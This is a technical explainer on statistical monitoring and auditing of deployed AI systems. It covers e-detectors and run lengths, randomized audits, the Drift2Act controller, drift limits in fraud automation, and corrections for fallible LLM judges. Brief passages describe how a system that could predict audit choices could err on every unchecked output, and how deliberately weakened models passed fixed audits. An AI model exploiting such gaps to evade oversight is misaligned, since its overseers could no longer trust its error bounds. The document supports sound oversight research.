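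The delay caused by good early results was clearest in about 12,000 recordings from a ship's gas turbine whose compressor starts healthy and slowly wears out. A betting monitor that used all the past data raised the alarm 1,416 recordings late on average, compared with 419 when it used a window of 200.

These monitors ruled out cut-offs that were breaking the limit, but they did not show that the remaining cut-offs were safe. The false-alarm bound also applies to each cut-off separately, so it gives no guarantee to a developer who keeps switching to whichever surviving cut-off looks best.

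### A bounded chance of a false alarm, or a long average wait for one

A simple way to keep a good record from delaying detection is to give the gambler a fresh dollar whenever the wealth falls below one. Even after 1,000 clean labels, a 5% error rate then takes about 73 labels to detect, as before. But every fresh dollar is another chance of a false alarm. With the stake of 4.04, two errors in a row turn one dollar into 25, which is enough to sound the alarm. If a healthy assistant errs 0.5% of the time, false alarms would come at least about once a week.

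Developers who use restarts therefore need a different standard, the average run length, which is the expected time until the first false alarm when nothing is wrong. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, contrast this standard with a bound on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the average run length is finite, a false alarm is certain eventually, but the detection delay can have a bound that does not depend on when the breach starts. No such bound on the delay is possible when the chance of ever raising a false alarm is bounded.

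Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, give a general way to guarantee an average run length. Before every label, a new gambler joins with one dollar and plays a separate game from then on. Let M_t be the total wealth of all the gamblers after t labels. While the system is healthy none of them can expect to profit, so the expected total is never more than the expected number of dollars put in, which equals the number of labels. For every rule τ for when to stop,

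E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ].

Shin and colleagues define an e-detector as any nonnegative measure of evidence that satisfies this inequality. If the alarm sounds when M reaches A, the inequality implies that the expected time until a false alarm is at least A. The argument does not require i.i.d. data.

Computing the gamblers' total wealth, M_t, takes little computation when they all use the same stakes. If L_t is the factor by which label t multiplies each gambler's wealth, then M_t = L_t × (M_{t−1} + 1). The gambler who restarts with one dollar only after falling below that amount has wealth W_t = L_t × max(W_{t−1}, 1). W_t never exceeds M_t, so with the same threshold it never triggers the alarm earlier.

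For the assistant, setting A at 365,000 labels guarantees an average of at least a year before a false alarm. A 5% error rate then takes at most about 310 labels to detect, no matter when that rate begins.

Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on eight seasons of the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. They set the monitor to detect a rise in the team's average points margin from −1 or worse to above +1, and assumed only that no game would have a margin of more than 80 points. With A at 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the alarm sounded during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned to the team.

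A monitor with a long average run length can still often raise false alarms early. For example, one that raises a false alarm on the first label half the time, and otherwise waits two years, has an average run length of about a year. Ramdas therefore also requires the chance of a false alarm within the first n labels to be at most n/A. E-detectors meet this requirement automatically. With A at 365,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days is at most about 8%.

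A developer whose staff can investigate an alarm in an afternoon would probably accept one false alarm a year in exchange for faster detection. If the developer would permanently withdraw the product after an alarm, it makes more sense to limit the chance of any false alarm over the product's lifetime.

Restarts can keep that lifetime bound if the gamblers share a single dollar. Suppose the gambler who joins at label s receives 1/(s(s + 1)) dollars. These amounts add up to one dollar over an endless stream, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most δ. Later gamblers start with less and need longer to reach 20 dollars. A 5% error rate takes about 410 labels to detect after 1,000 clean labels, about 690 after a clean year and about 920 after a clean century. As Shin and colleagues note, the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the breach's start time. This is much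 slower than proportional growth, but no fixed limit on the delay holds for every start time.

### When the expected delay is infinite

So far a fixed limit has separated healthy systems from failing ones, but a developer may have no such limit and only want to know whether the assistant has changed. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) studies this problem. In its setting, outputs are i.i.d. from one unknown source up to time T and i.i.d. from another afterwards, and both sources belong to the same broad class. A system is healthy if it never changes, so an assistant with a constant error rate of 5% since launch counts as healthy.

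In this setting, any monitor with a bounded chance of ever raising a false alarm has an infinite expected delay in detecting a change. Suppose the bound is 5% and the error rate moves from 1% to 5% after ten labels. The chance that the first ten labels are all correct is about 90% at a 1% error rate and 60% at 5%. On a stream with a 5% error rate from the start, any alarm is false, so the chance of one is at most 5%. If that stream begins with ten correct labels, the chance of an alarm is therefore at most 0.05/0.60, or about 8%. The same limit applies to the changed stream if it begins with ten correct labels, because later labels then have the same distribution in both streams. The monitor therefore has at least a 0.90 × 0.92 = 83% chance of never reporting the change.

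If the change comes later, the monitor has more earlier labels to compare with the new ones. For a change after 100 labels, the same reasoning guarantees only that the chance the monitor never raises an alarm is at least about one in 10^70. This is because any record of 100 labels is at least 5^−100 times as likely at an error rate of 1% as at 5%. A chance that small would hardly worry a developer, but any positive chance of an infinite delay makes the expected delay infinite.

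The argument applies when the changed behaviour would have counted as healthy if it had been there from the start, and when the old and new behaviours can produce the same set of finite records. It does not apply to a monitor with a fixed limit of 1%, because a constant error rate of 5% is never healthy under that limit.

Saha and Ramdas instead bound the delay with high probability. Their monitor considers every constant error rate that could explain the whole record. Against each one it runs gamblers who join at every label and share one dollar, and it raises an alarm only when the gamblers have won against all the candidates. With α as the permitted chance of ever raising a false alarm, the delay is at most about

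(ln(1/α) + O(ln T))/I,

where O(ln T) is a term that grows no faster than a multiple of ln T. The quantity I is the fastest average growth of log-wealth against the old error rate. For a move from 1% to 5% it is 0.0413 per label, the same growth as in the earlier example. The probability that the bound holds approaches 1 as α shrinks, provided the record before the change is long compared with the numerator. The monitor needs that record to learn what the old error rate was. If the developer guarantees only an average run length of A, the numerator is ln A and the ln T term disappears.

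The paper's bound is approximate. After a year of unchanged service, with α at 5% and the paper's way of dividing the dollar, the bound's leading terms come to about 520 labels. The exact calculation also takes more computation than a simple e-detector, since the total grows with the square of the number of labels.

### Errors before the alarm

The harm a breach does before the alarm is roughly the number of answers given during the delay times the excess error rate. The following figures assume a limit of 1%, a gambler who has one dollar when the breach starts and uses the best stake, and one label for every thousand answers.

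| Error rate after the breach | Labels until the alarm | Time until the alarm | Wrong answers above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | under 2 hours | 2,900 |
| 2% | 765 | 18 hours | 7,700 |
| 1.1% | 61,000 | 2 months | 61,000 |
| 1.01% | 6 million | 16 years | 600,000 |

Slight breaches cause more excess errors in total before the alarm than severe ones. If the excess is a tenth as large, detecting it takes about a hundred times as many labels, so about ten times as many excess errors occur. No finite limit on excess errors therefore holds for every possible breach. A developer can get a limit only by declaring an indifference zone, for example by treating any error rate up to 1.1% as tolerable. A larger breach would then cause at most about 61,000 excess errors on average before the alarm, but a breach inside the zone could continue forever.

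The error limit permits far more errors than a severe breach adds before the alarm. With a 1% limit, an assistant that answers a million questions a day can give 10,000 wrong answers daily without exceeding the limit. If it runs indefinitely, its total errors can therefore grow without bound, even if a monitor detects every breach instantly.

Labelling more answers proportionally reduces the excess errors before the alarm. If the judge labelled every answer, the alarm for a 5% error rate would come after about 73 answers and three excess errors. But if each label arrived a day late, the assistant would give another million answers before the alarm, including about 40,000 excess errors.

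After an alarm, the developer may want to withdraw the bad answers, which requires knowing when the breach began. Saha and Ramdas (2025) use the data up to the alarm to construct a set of possible starting times, and their method works with any detection procedure. If the monitor guarantees only an average run length, no such set can contain the true starting time with a fixed probability in every case, because the alarm may have sounded before any breach. Their guarantee therefore applies only if the breach began before the alarm, which the developer cannot know for certain.

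## Can random audits bound the errors however the system changes?

Random audits can bound the number of errors a system has already made, however the system changes. For each output, the auditor privately decides at random whether to check it, with a known probability. Each error therefore has a known chance of being found, so the auditor can bound the total so far without assuming anything about how the system, its users or the world behave. The bound does not cover future outputs, and a small audit will usually miss a single disastrous output.

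### Counting errors with a lottery

Suppose the auditor labels each of the assistant's answers with probability q = 1/1,000, or about a thousand of the day's million. Let A_t be 1 if the auditor labels output t and 0 otherwise, and let X_t again be 1 if output t is an error. The estimated number of errors among the first n outputs is

(A_1X_1 + A_2X_2 + … + A_nX_n)/q.

Each error that the auditor finds therefore counts as 1,000 errors, a method statisticians call inverse-probability weighting. If output t is an error, its term is 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise zero, which averages to 1. If output t is correct, its term is always zero. The estimate is right on average for any sequence of errors, even one chosen by an enemy, because the only randomness in the calculation comes from the auditor's lottery.

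Random audits work only if the system cannot predict which outputs will be checked. If the auditor checked every thousandth answer, a system could get all the others wrong and the audit would find nothing. The system must also commit to each output before the auditor randomly chooses whether to check it, and every output must have a chance of being chosen. The system may learn the auditor's earlier choices and adapt to them, since they reveal nothing about the next one. The labels must also be correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that single labels from people of unknown reliability generally do not determine the true accuracy.

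If the true number of errors is N, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(N(1 − q)/q). An assistant with a 1% error rate gives 10,000 wrong answers a day, and a one-day estimate is typically off by about 3,200. After 100 days, there are a million wrong answers and the estimate is typically off by about 32,000, or 3% of the total.

A gambler's wealth again gives a bound that holds at all times. Let N_n be the true number of errors so far and K_n the number that the auditor has found. For any fixed λ above zero, define the wealth as

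e^(−λK_n) / (1 − q + q e^(−λ))^(N_n).

A correct output leaves the wealth unchanged. An error multiplies it by a factor that depends on the draw and averages exactly 1. Nobody can compute this wealth, because N_n is unknown, but Ville's inequality still applies to it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the wealth never reaches 1/δ, which means that for every n

N_n ≤ (λK_n + ln(1/δ)) / (−ln(1 − q + q e^(−λ))).

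Suppose the auditor chose λ = 0.08 and δ = 5% in advance and has found 1,000 errors after 100 days. The estimate is a million errors and the upper bound is about 1.08 million, so the average error rate since launch was at most 1.08%. That holds even if the developer replaced the model ten times. With this λ, the bound is always at least 4% above the estimate, but the auditor can remove this minimum gap by splitting the starting dollar among a series of ever smaller values of λ.

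Howard and colleagues use the same reasoning for experiments in which people's outcomes are fixed and only the assignment to treatment is random. They also subtract a prediction of each outcome before weighting. Good predictions make the estimate more precise, and it stays right on average even if the predictions are bad.

### Using an audit to control the system

An audit measures errors but does not limit them. If the assistant gave only wrong answers, the auditor would correctly report a bound of about 100%. Somebody has to act on the results to keep errors low.

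*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) applies random audits to software that labels biological cells by type. Experts review a random sample of each batch, and an adjustable rule decides which cells the software may label alone. When the software does badly on one cell type, the rule lets it label fewer of those cells alone. The method controls the long-run error rate for each type, however the cells or the models change. The scores that guide the rule may depend on the current batch, but the software must fix them before the experts draw their sample.

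Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, instead seek a guarantee for every recent window. Their controller, Drift2Act, samples outputs uniformly at random from the latest window and calculates the share of errors in the sample, R̂_t. It then adds a margin to get an upper bound on the error rate in the whole window:

U_t = R̂_t + √(ln(π²n²/(6δ_t))/(2n)).

Here n is the number of labels and δ_t is the permitted chance of a mistake at step t. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how much the average of n values between 0 and 1 is likely to differ from its expected value. The n² lets the controller keep adding labels until it has enough.

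If U_t is within the limit, the model keeps working and the controller can make minor corrections, such as recalibrating the model's confidence. If U_t exceeds the limit, the model abstains or hands cases to people, and the controller schedules retraining or a return to an earlier version. Drift2Act lets a system run only while there is evidence that it is within the limit, whereas an ordinary monitor lets it run until there is evidence of a breach. A shortage of labels therefore stops the model rather than letting a failure go undetected.

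Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on tissue images from a series of hospitals, on pictures that switch between styles such as sketches and paintings, and on small photographs with artificial changes. The error rate limit was 20%, the window held 1,024 outputs, and labels arrived 50 steps late. A violation is a step at which the deployed model's error rate exceeded the limit. A label costs 0.05 units and retraining costs 12.

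| Method | Violations, tissue images | Violations, picture styles | Violations, altered photographs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm without action | 46 | 63 | 52 | 3–4 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 9 | 14 | 10 | 36–45 |
| Constant adaptation | 3 | 6 | 4 | 52–64 |
| Controller without the upper bound | 7 | 11 | 8 | 17–23 |
| Full controller | 0 | 1 | 0 | 21–30 |

Detection took about 20 steps on the tissue images with or without the upper bound. The bound prevented the model from returning to normal work too early, and recovery took 62 steps with it and 98 without it. With a total budget of 1,000 labels instead of 3,000, recovery took 86 steps and there were two violations.

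The published settings do not fully explain these results. The paper's largest request is for 64 labels. Even if all 64 are error-free, the formula gives an upper bound of 31% at the first step and 45% at the thousandth, far above the 20% limit. Passing would take about 180 error-free labels at the first step and 370 at the thousandth. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the general idea of checking labels before resuming work than for this bound.

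### The price of endless windows

The main theorem about Drift2Act covers a fixed number of steps. An appendix extends it to an endless stream by dividing δ among the steps, as with the daily significance tests earlier. The failure probability at step t is at most δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²), so the chance that any upper bound is ever too low is at most δ.

Smaller budgets require more labels. Suppose the assistant's auditor treats each day as a window, fixes the sample size in advance and sets δ at 5%. The third column below uses Hoeffding's inequality with a margin of one percentage point, and the last two use a sharper bound for labels that are either 0 or 1.

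| Window | Failure budget | Labels for a margin of 0.01 (Hoeffding) | Labels to rule out a 2% error rate if 1% of the sample are errors | Labels to rule out a 1% error rate if the sample has no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 33 | 17,500 | 1,100 | 350 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 33 million | 86,500 | 5,500 | 1,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 33 trillion | 156,000 | 10,000 | 3,100 |

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many labels because it allows for the most variable case, an error rate of 50%. With either bound, the number of labels needed per window grows only with the logarithm of the window number. The millionth daily window, about 2,700 years away, needs less than twice as many labels as the thousandth.

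Even so, no fixed daily number of labels is enough forever. With 1,000 labels a day and no errors among them, the auditor could certify an error rate below 1% for the first 26 days but not on the 27th. The auditor could then label more answers or use longer windows. Alternatively, the auditor could allow each window's bound a 5% chance of being wrong. The number of daily labels would then stay constant, but up to one bound in twenty could be wrong in the long run.

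The bound on the total number of errors since launch avoids this problem, because labeling a constant share of outputs is enough to maintain it. But a bad week can have little effect on an average since launch, which is the reason for using windows.

### Rare errors

To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below p, an auditor must label about 3/p outputs and find no errors. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a limit of one in a million, the auditor would have to label about three million outputs without finding an error.

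At a thousand labels a day, that takes more than eight years. In that time the assistant would give three billion answers, and at an error rate of one in a million, about 3,000 of them would be wrong. A judge that labelled every answer would need only three days. Even a system with a true error rate of one in two million, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of passing the test.

Random audits are even less useful against a single disaster. The auditor misses any particular output with probability 1 − q, which is 99.9% for the assistant. To have a 95% chance of catching one disastrous answer, the auditor would have to label 95% of all answers. With q at 1/1,000, a disaster would have to happen about 3,000 times for the auditor to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even when the auditor catches a disastrous answer, the user has already received it.

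Engineers met the same problem in aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. This requires a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. At that rate, a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy of the system running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

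Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They used data on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, removing bugs had cut the failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, the testing time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

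The other shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. The calculated reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence were too weak to justify assuming it.

Slow systems that engineers can test quickly are an exception. A system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 16 days of testing. The exception doesn't cover a flight control system, which receives ten or more inputs a second, and speeding up the test doesn't help if checking each answer is slow.

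Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that such requirements are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. For example, under the uniform prior used earlier, a system that has given n correct answers in a row has only about a 50% chance of giving n more. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

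### Adding other evidence to the tests

Later researchers tried to reduce testing by combining it with other evidence, such as a simple design or a good record for an earlier version. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete prior distribution, which few assessors can honestly give. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs. As Salako and Muhammad explain, it updates every prior that agrees with those beliefs and takes the least favourable result.

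Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before testing that a program has no faults, and has no further opinion. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability lies just above the limit on the failure rate, where clean tests do the least to rule it out. With a limit of one in a million, n clean tests then give a confidence of

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−n/1,000,000))

that the failure rate is within the limit. Reaching 95% takes about 750,000 clean tests instead of three million. An assessor who starts at 70% needs about 2.1 million.

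The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the prior evidence, which the tests can't replace. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* advises assessors to gather enough of this evidence before they start testing, because if it is weak and the tests may be correlated, a long run of successes can eventually increase doubt. An assessor who makes worst-case assumptions may take the successes as a sign that the system is good, but not quite good enough. Conservative Bayesian inference offers much less help for a chatbot already known to make mistakes than for a small safety program, because nobody could start with 90% confidence that the chatbot has no faults.

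### From the last window to the next

Auditing a system's past answers cannot guarantee a limit on its current errors. Deng (2026) proves this in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* for payments that a model approves or blocks automatically. Two possible worlds can have identical records up to now, including every input, score, audit and label, while the model's current decisions, whose labels nobody has seen yet, are all right in one world and all wrong in the other. Any rule based on the records must make the same choice in both worlds, so it cannot guarantee an error rate below 100% for the decisions it allows.

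To extend the bound to current decisions, the auditor has to assume a limit on drift. Deng's condition is

current error rate ≤ average error rate in the audited window + L × average age of the labels,

where L is the largest permitted rise per period. The model may act automatically only if the upper bound from the audit plus this drift allowance is within the limit. Old labels therefore use up part of the error limit. With a limit of 1%, no drift and a 5% chance of a mistake, an auditor needs 299 clean labels. If drift uses up half the limit, the number rises to 598, and if it uses up nine tenths, to 2,995. If it uses up the whole limit, no number of labels is enough.

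Deng gives an example from online payments with a 2% limit on fraud among approved transactions. The auditor had 6,643 labels with an average age of 15 days, and 85 of them marked fraud. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, so the model could approve payments automatically if the auditor assumed no drift. But that left less than a tenth of a percentage point for drift, so the approval would have been valid only if the fraud rate could rise by no more than about 0.006 percentage points a day. On the day in question, 1.48% of the approved payments were fraudulent.

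Deng repeated the calculation on four datasets, with simulated audits and label delays. The table gives the average share of cases the model could handle automatically. The permitted drift per period is expressed as a percentage of the error limit. A period is a day for online payments, an hour for card payments, a time step for Bitcoin transactions and a month for account applications.

| Data | No drift | 1% drift | 2.5% drift | 5% drift | 10% drift |
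|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 84.4% | 53.0% | 5.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Card payments | 67.4% | 40.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 81.3% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Synthetic account applications | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Deng also calculated which combinations of audit rate, label delay and share of automated cases could pass even if the auditor found no errors. For card payments, where the limit was only 0.1%, half the combinations could pass without drift, but only 2.1% could when drift per period was 5% of the limit. The other datasets were less sensitive to drift, and at the same relative drift, 66.7% of the combinations could still pass for online payments and 35.4% for Bitcoin transactions.

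More auditing reduces human review only up to a point, because audits use the same staff that automation is meant to free. For online payments with a three-day label delay, people had to review 27.0% of cases when the audit rate was 5%, 23.2% when it was 10% and 37.6% when it was 30%. The model could automate fewer cases at the 5% rate than at 10%, and at 30% most of the reviews were audits.

The hardest part is choosing L, the assumed limit on drift. In a stress test where the current error rate was slightly above the error limit, wrongful approval occurred in up to 99.96% of trials when drift was assumed to be zero, and in at most 4.06% when L was correct, in line with the 5% allowance. Assuming 1.5 times the true drift cut the wrongful approval rate to 0.045%, but also cut the chance of approving a safe policy from 29.5% to 1.2%. Past audits were too sparse to determine L. The drift limits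 Deng could derive from them were typically 8 to 16 times the entire error limit.

L is therefore a judgement about the future that the audit cannot check in advance. For the assistant, a reasonable L might cover a slow change in what people ask, but it might not be enough if its provider replaced the model overnight.

Drift2Act has the same gap. Its upper bound describes a window of past outputs that ends 50 outputs ago, because labels arrive late. After a sudden failure, the model can exceed the limit for a while before enough bad outputs enter the window.

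### Aiming audits at weak spots

Auditors often have a good idea of where errors are likely. They can label those outputs more often and still estimate the total number of errors, as long as every output has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. An error found in an output selected with probability q_t then counts as 1/q_t errors.

Suppose a tenth of the assistant's answers are medical and contain 5,000 errors a day, while the rest contain 100. A uniform audit with 1,000 labels estimates the total with a standard deviation of about 2,260. If the auditor instead spends half the labels on medical answers, each medical error found counts as 200 and each non-medical error as 1,800, and the standard deviation falls to about 1,080. If the auditor is wrong about where the errors are, the estimate becomes less precise but is still right on average.

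Researchers have combined this weighting with bounds that hold at all times. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) works out how much a poor choice of selection probabilities slows the growth of the gambler's wealth. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses weighting to bound the probability of failures that testers have not yet seen, while letting them change which tasks they sample during testing. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses predictions of which records in a dataset are wrong to guide the audit. Its method typically reached the target precision with far fewer labels than competing methods.

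An AI system's own confidence can also guide the audit. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) does this for data labelling, and its guarantees hold even if the stated confidence is inaccurate. Error rates mostly stayed close to the target across four tasks, but the method that saved the most labels tended to exceed it on a collection of photographs.

An auditor can use changes in the inputs to decide when to label more outputs. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) proves that if an auditor labels a share b of outputs and uses only earlier labels to decide when to label, the worst-case detection delay includes a wait of about 1/b outputs for the next label. For the assistant, that wait is about 1,000 answers. An auditor who also watches the inputs can avoid it if the harmful change affects those inputs.

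But inputs can change without the model making more errors. Cao studied a model trained on Californian data to predict people's incomes. The inputs from Washington, D.C., and South Dakota differed from the Californian ones by similar amounts, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in D.C. and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. An auditor who labels more whenever the inputs change may therefore label almost everything after a harmless shift.

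Many audits of AI systems are less formal. Testers try a few dozen cases, follow their suspicions and stop when they have seen enough. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows that even such a search can rigorously test the claim that a system meets a minimum accuracy in every group of cases above a certain size, though not claims about its average performance. If the claim is true, a gambler who bets on errors can't expect to profit, whichever groups they choose. A large profit is therefore strong evidence that at least one group is below the minimum.

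In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues audited a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The minimum acceptable accuracy was 83%. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given the category labels. If it sampled only from the weakest, a gambler who bet that accuracy was 73% rather than 83% would need about 25 labels to turn one dollar into 20. But the error rate in that sample would be 42%, compared with 12% overall.

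Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it. Zhou and colleagues also tested systems they had deliberately made weak at chemistry questions. Auditors with fixed sampling plans often missed this weakness and passed the systems. A pass shows that a system is good in every large group only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weak group.

Lamaakal and colleagues suggest using most labels on suspected weak spots and reserving a small share for uniform sampling, so that the overall error rate can still be bounded. If the assistant's auditor reserved 200 of the 1,000 daily labels and found no errors among them, the 95% upper bound for that day would be about 15,000 wrong answers, compared with 3,000 if all 1,000 were chosen at random and revealed no errors.

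## What is left of the bound when the judge makes mistakes?

The bound still holds, but it applies to the rate at which the judge flags outputs as errors, which can differ from the rate of real errors. Running the evaluation longer measures the flag rate more precisely, but the bound still doesn't cover errors that the judge cannot recognise. To bound real errors, a developer also has to know how often the judge is wrong, and the judge's error rate can change.

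### A doubled error rate that the dashboard misses

Suppose the assistant's judge is another language model, which catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of good answers. If the true error rate is 1%, the judge correctly flags 0.9% of all answers and wrongly flags 1.98%. It therefore flags 2.88% of answers in total, and more than two thirds of those flags are false.

Suppose the true error rate doubles to 2% while the catch rate falls to 45%, perhaps because a software update has made the assistant's mistakes more plausible. The judge again correctly flags 0.9% of all answers and now wrongly flags 1.96%, for a total of 2.86%. The assistant is giving 10,000 more wrong answers a day, but the flag rate on the dashboard barely changes.

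In general, if r is the true error rate, c the catch rate and f the share of good outputs that the judge wrongly flags, the flag rate is

m = c r + f(1 − r),

and therefore

r = (m − f)/(c − f).

The judge's verdicts give only m, so to calculate r, the developer must also know c and f for the outputs the system is producing now. A developer who used the old values after the update would calculate an error rate of 0.98%, less than half the true one. If the developer knows only that c is between 80% and 95% and f is between 1.5% and 2.5%, a flag rate of 2.88% is consistent with any error rate from 0.4% to 1.8%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes c and f in its estimate of a model's performance, and lets them differ between kinds of output.

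Measuring the judge can take more trusted labels than measuring the assistant. Estimating f to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 75,000 good answers with trusted labels. Estimating the assistant's error rate directly to the same precision takes about 38,000 trusted labels. Measuring f first saves labels only if the developer can reuse the estimate for a long time.

High agreement between the judge and experts is little reassurance. When the error rate is 1%, a judge that approved every answer would agree with the truth 99% of the time while catching no errors. The judge in the example agrees only 97.9% of the time. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with 99% agreement can still put a model's score one percentage point too high or too low, which is as large as the assistant's error rate.

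Judges that compare two answers have a similar problem. If a judge tends to prefer longer answers, either longer answers are better or the judge is biased. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the comparisons alone cannot show which is true, so any statistical correction for length depends on the analyst's prior assumptions. Across 15 language-model judges, the bias towards long answers was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones.

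### Correcting the judge with trusted labels

A developer can correct a cheap judge by having people label a few outputs as well. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* does this for each batch of outputs. The judge labels a large sample, and both the judge and people label a separate small one. The estimated error rate is

η × (flag rate in the large sample) + (true error rate in the small sample) − η × (flag rate in the small sample),

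where η is a weight of zero or more. Both samples come from the same stream, so the two flag rates are equal on average and cancel. The estimate is therefore right on average however bad the judge is, provided the developer chooses η before seeing the batch. The judge may even change from one batch to the next. After the software update in the example, the flag rate would still be 2.86%, but people would find errors in about 2% of the small sample, and the estimate would move to 2%.

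The monitor feeds these estimates into Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule, so the guarantee again covers only false alarms.

With η = 1, the example judge's many false flags would give the estimate about twice the variance it would have without the judge, even with unlimited machine labels. The best weight is about 0.31, at which 1,000 trusted labels give as precise an estimate as about 1,380 would without the judge. After the update, they would be equivalent to about 1,150. The paper's method estimates the best weight from recent batches. If the judge's flags are unrelated to real errors, the best weight is zero and the monitor relies on trusted labels alone.

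The paper tested the method on a small language model answering exam questions, with one trusted label and 15 machine labels at each step. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error rate exceeded its limit at step 280. A monitor with only the trusted labels raised the alarm at about step 530, and the prediction-powered monitor raised it at about step 500. The prediction-powered monitor saved about 30 trusted labels, or 6%, by using 7,500 machine labels. With the strongest judge, GPT-4.1, the alarm came at about step 450, which saved 15% of the trusted labels. In a test on increasingly noisy images, the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 800.

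The savings are modest partly because the corrected estimate for a batch can be anywhere from −η to 1 + η, while an ordinary error rate is between 0 and 1. The confidence bound has to allow for this wider range. The judge speeds up detection only if it reduces the variance enough to compensate, which requires its flags to be closely correlated with real errors.

### The most a model judge can save

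Dorner and colleagues worked out the most that any such correction can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, the judge can make each trusted label worth at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

labels, no matter how many machine labels the developer adds. They then prove that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the system's own accuracy. In that case the judge can at best halve the number of trusted labels.

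For example, suppose the assistant errs on 1% of answers, and the judge catches every error but also flags another 1% of answers by mistake. Half the flags are then wrong, so people still have to check many flagged answers to learn what share are real errors. The formula gives a factor of 1.98.

A better judge can save more. If the judge makes k times as many mistakes as the system, it can save at most a factor of 2/k, so a tenfold saving requires a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the system. For the assistant, the judge would have to be right about at least 99.8% of answers.

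In practice, the savings were often well below the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible savings factor for language models judging each other on a multiple-choice exam and on a test of chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting judges express degrees of confidence raised the factor, but it still did not exceed two when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

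The theorem assumes that the developer picks outputs for trusted labelling uniformly at random, so a better way of choosing them might save more labels. Dorner and colleagues found that grouping similar questions saved few extra labels. The developer could also send people the outputs about which the judge is least certain. Li (2026) reports in *Who Drifted* that Sfyraki and Wang have since proved that, for this kind of estimate, such adaptive sampling is no better in the long run than labelling at a fixed rate.

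### When the judge changes

A commercial model used as the judge can change without notice when its provider releases a new version. If the judge becomes stricter, the assistant's scores fall even if the assistant has not changed. Li's method distinguishes a change in the judge from a change in the assistant by using anchors, which are old outputs with fixed human labels. The current judge regularly rescores the anchors, and a second wealth process tests whether the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels has changed. Because the anchors are fixed, a change in the assistant cannot affect this gap.

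If the anchor alarm sounds before the quality alarm, or within a set number of outputs after it, the method attributes the fault to the judge, and otherwise to the assistant. Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 outputs with a change after the first 300. There were 200 anchors, and the judge scored one of them after every five outputs.

In one test, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on a set of assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on a set of summaries, typically after about 500 outputs. In another test, Li told the judge to mark more strictly. With a window of 300 outputs, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the assistant answers and in every run on the summaries. By comparison, an ordinary significance test on recent anchor scores, repeated after every new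 score, raised false alarms on 75% of streams of assistant answers in which nothing changed.

The anchors must quickly reveal a change in the judge. With only 50 anchors, and one score for every 20 outputs, the method wrongly attributed the change to the assistant in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed, because the stricter scores triggered the quality alarm long before the anchor alarm went off.

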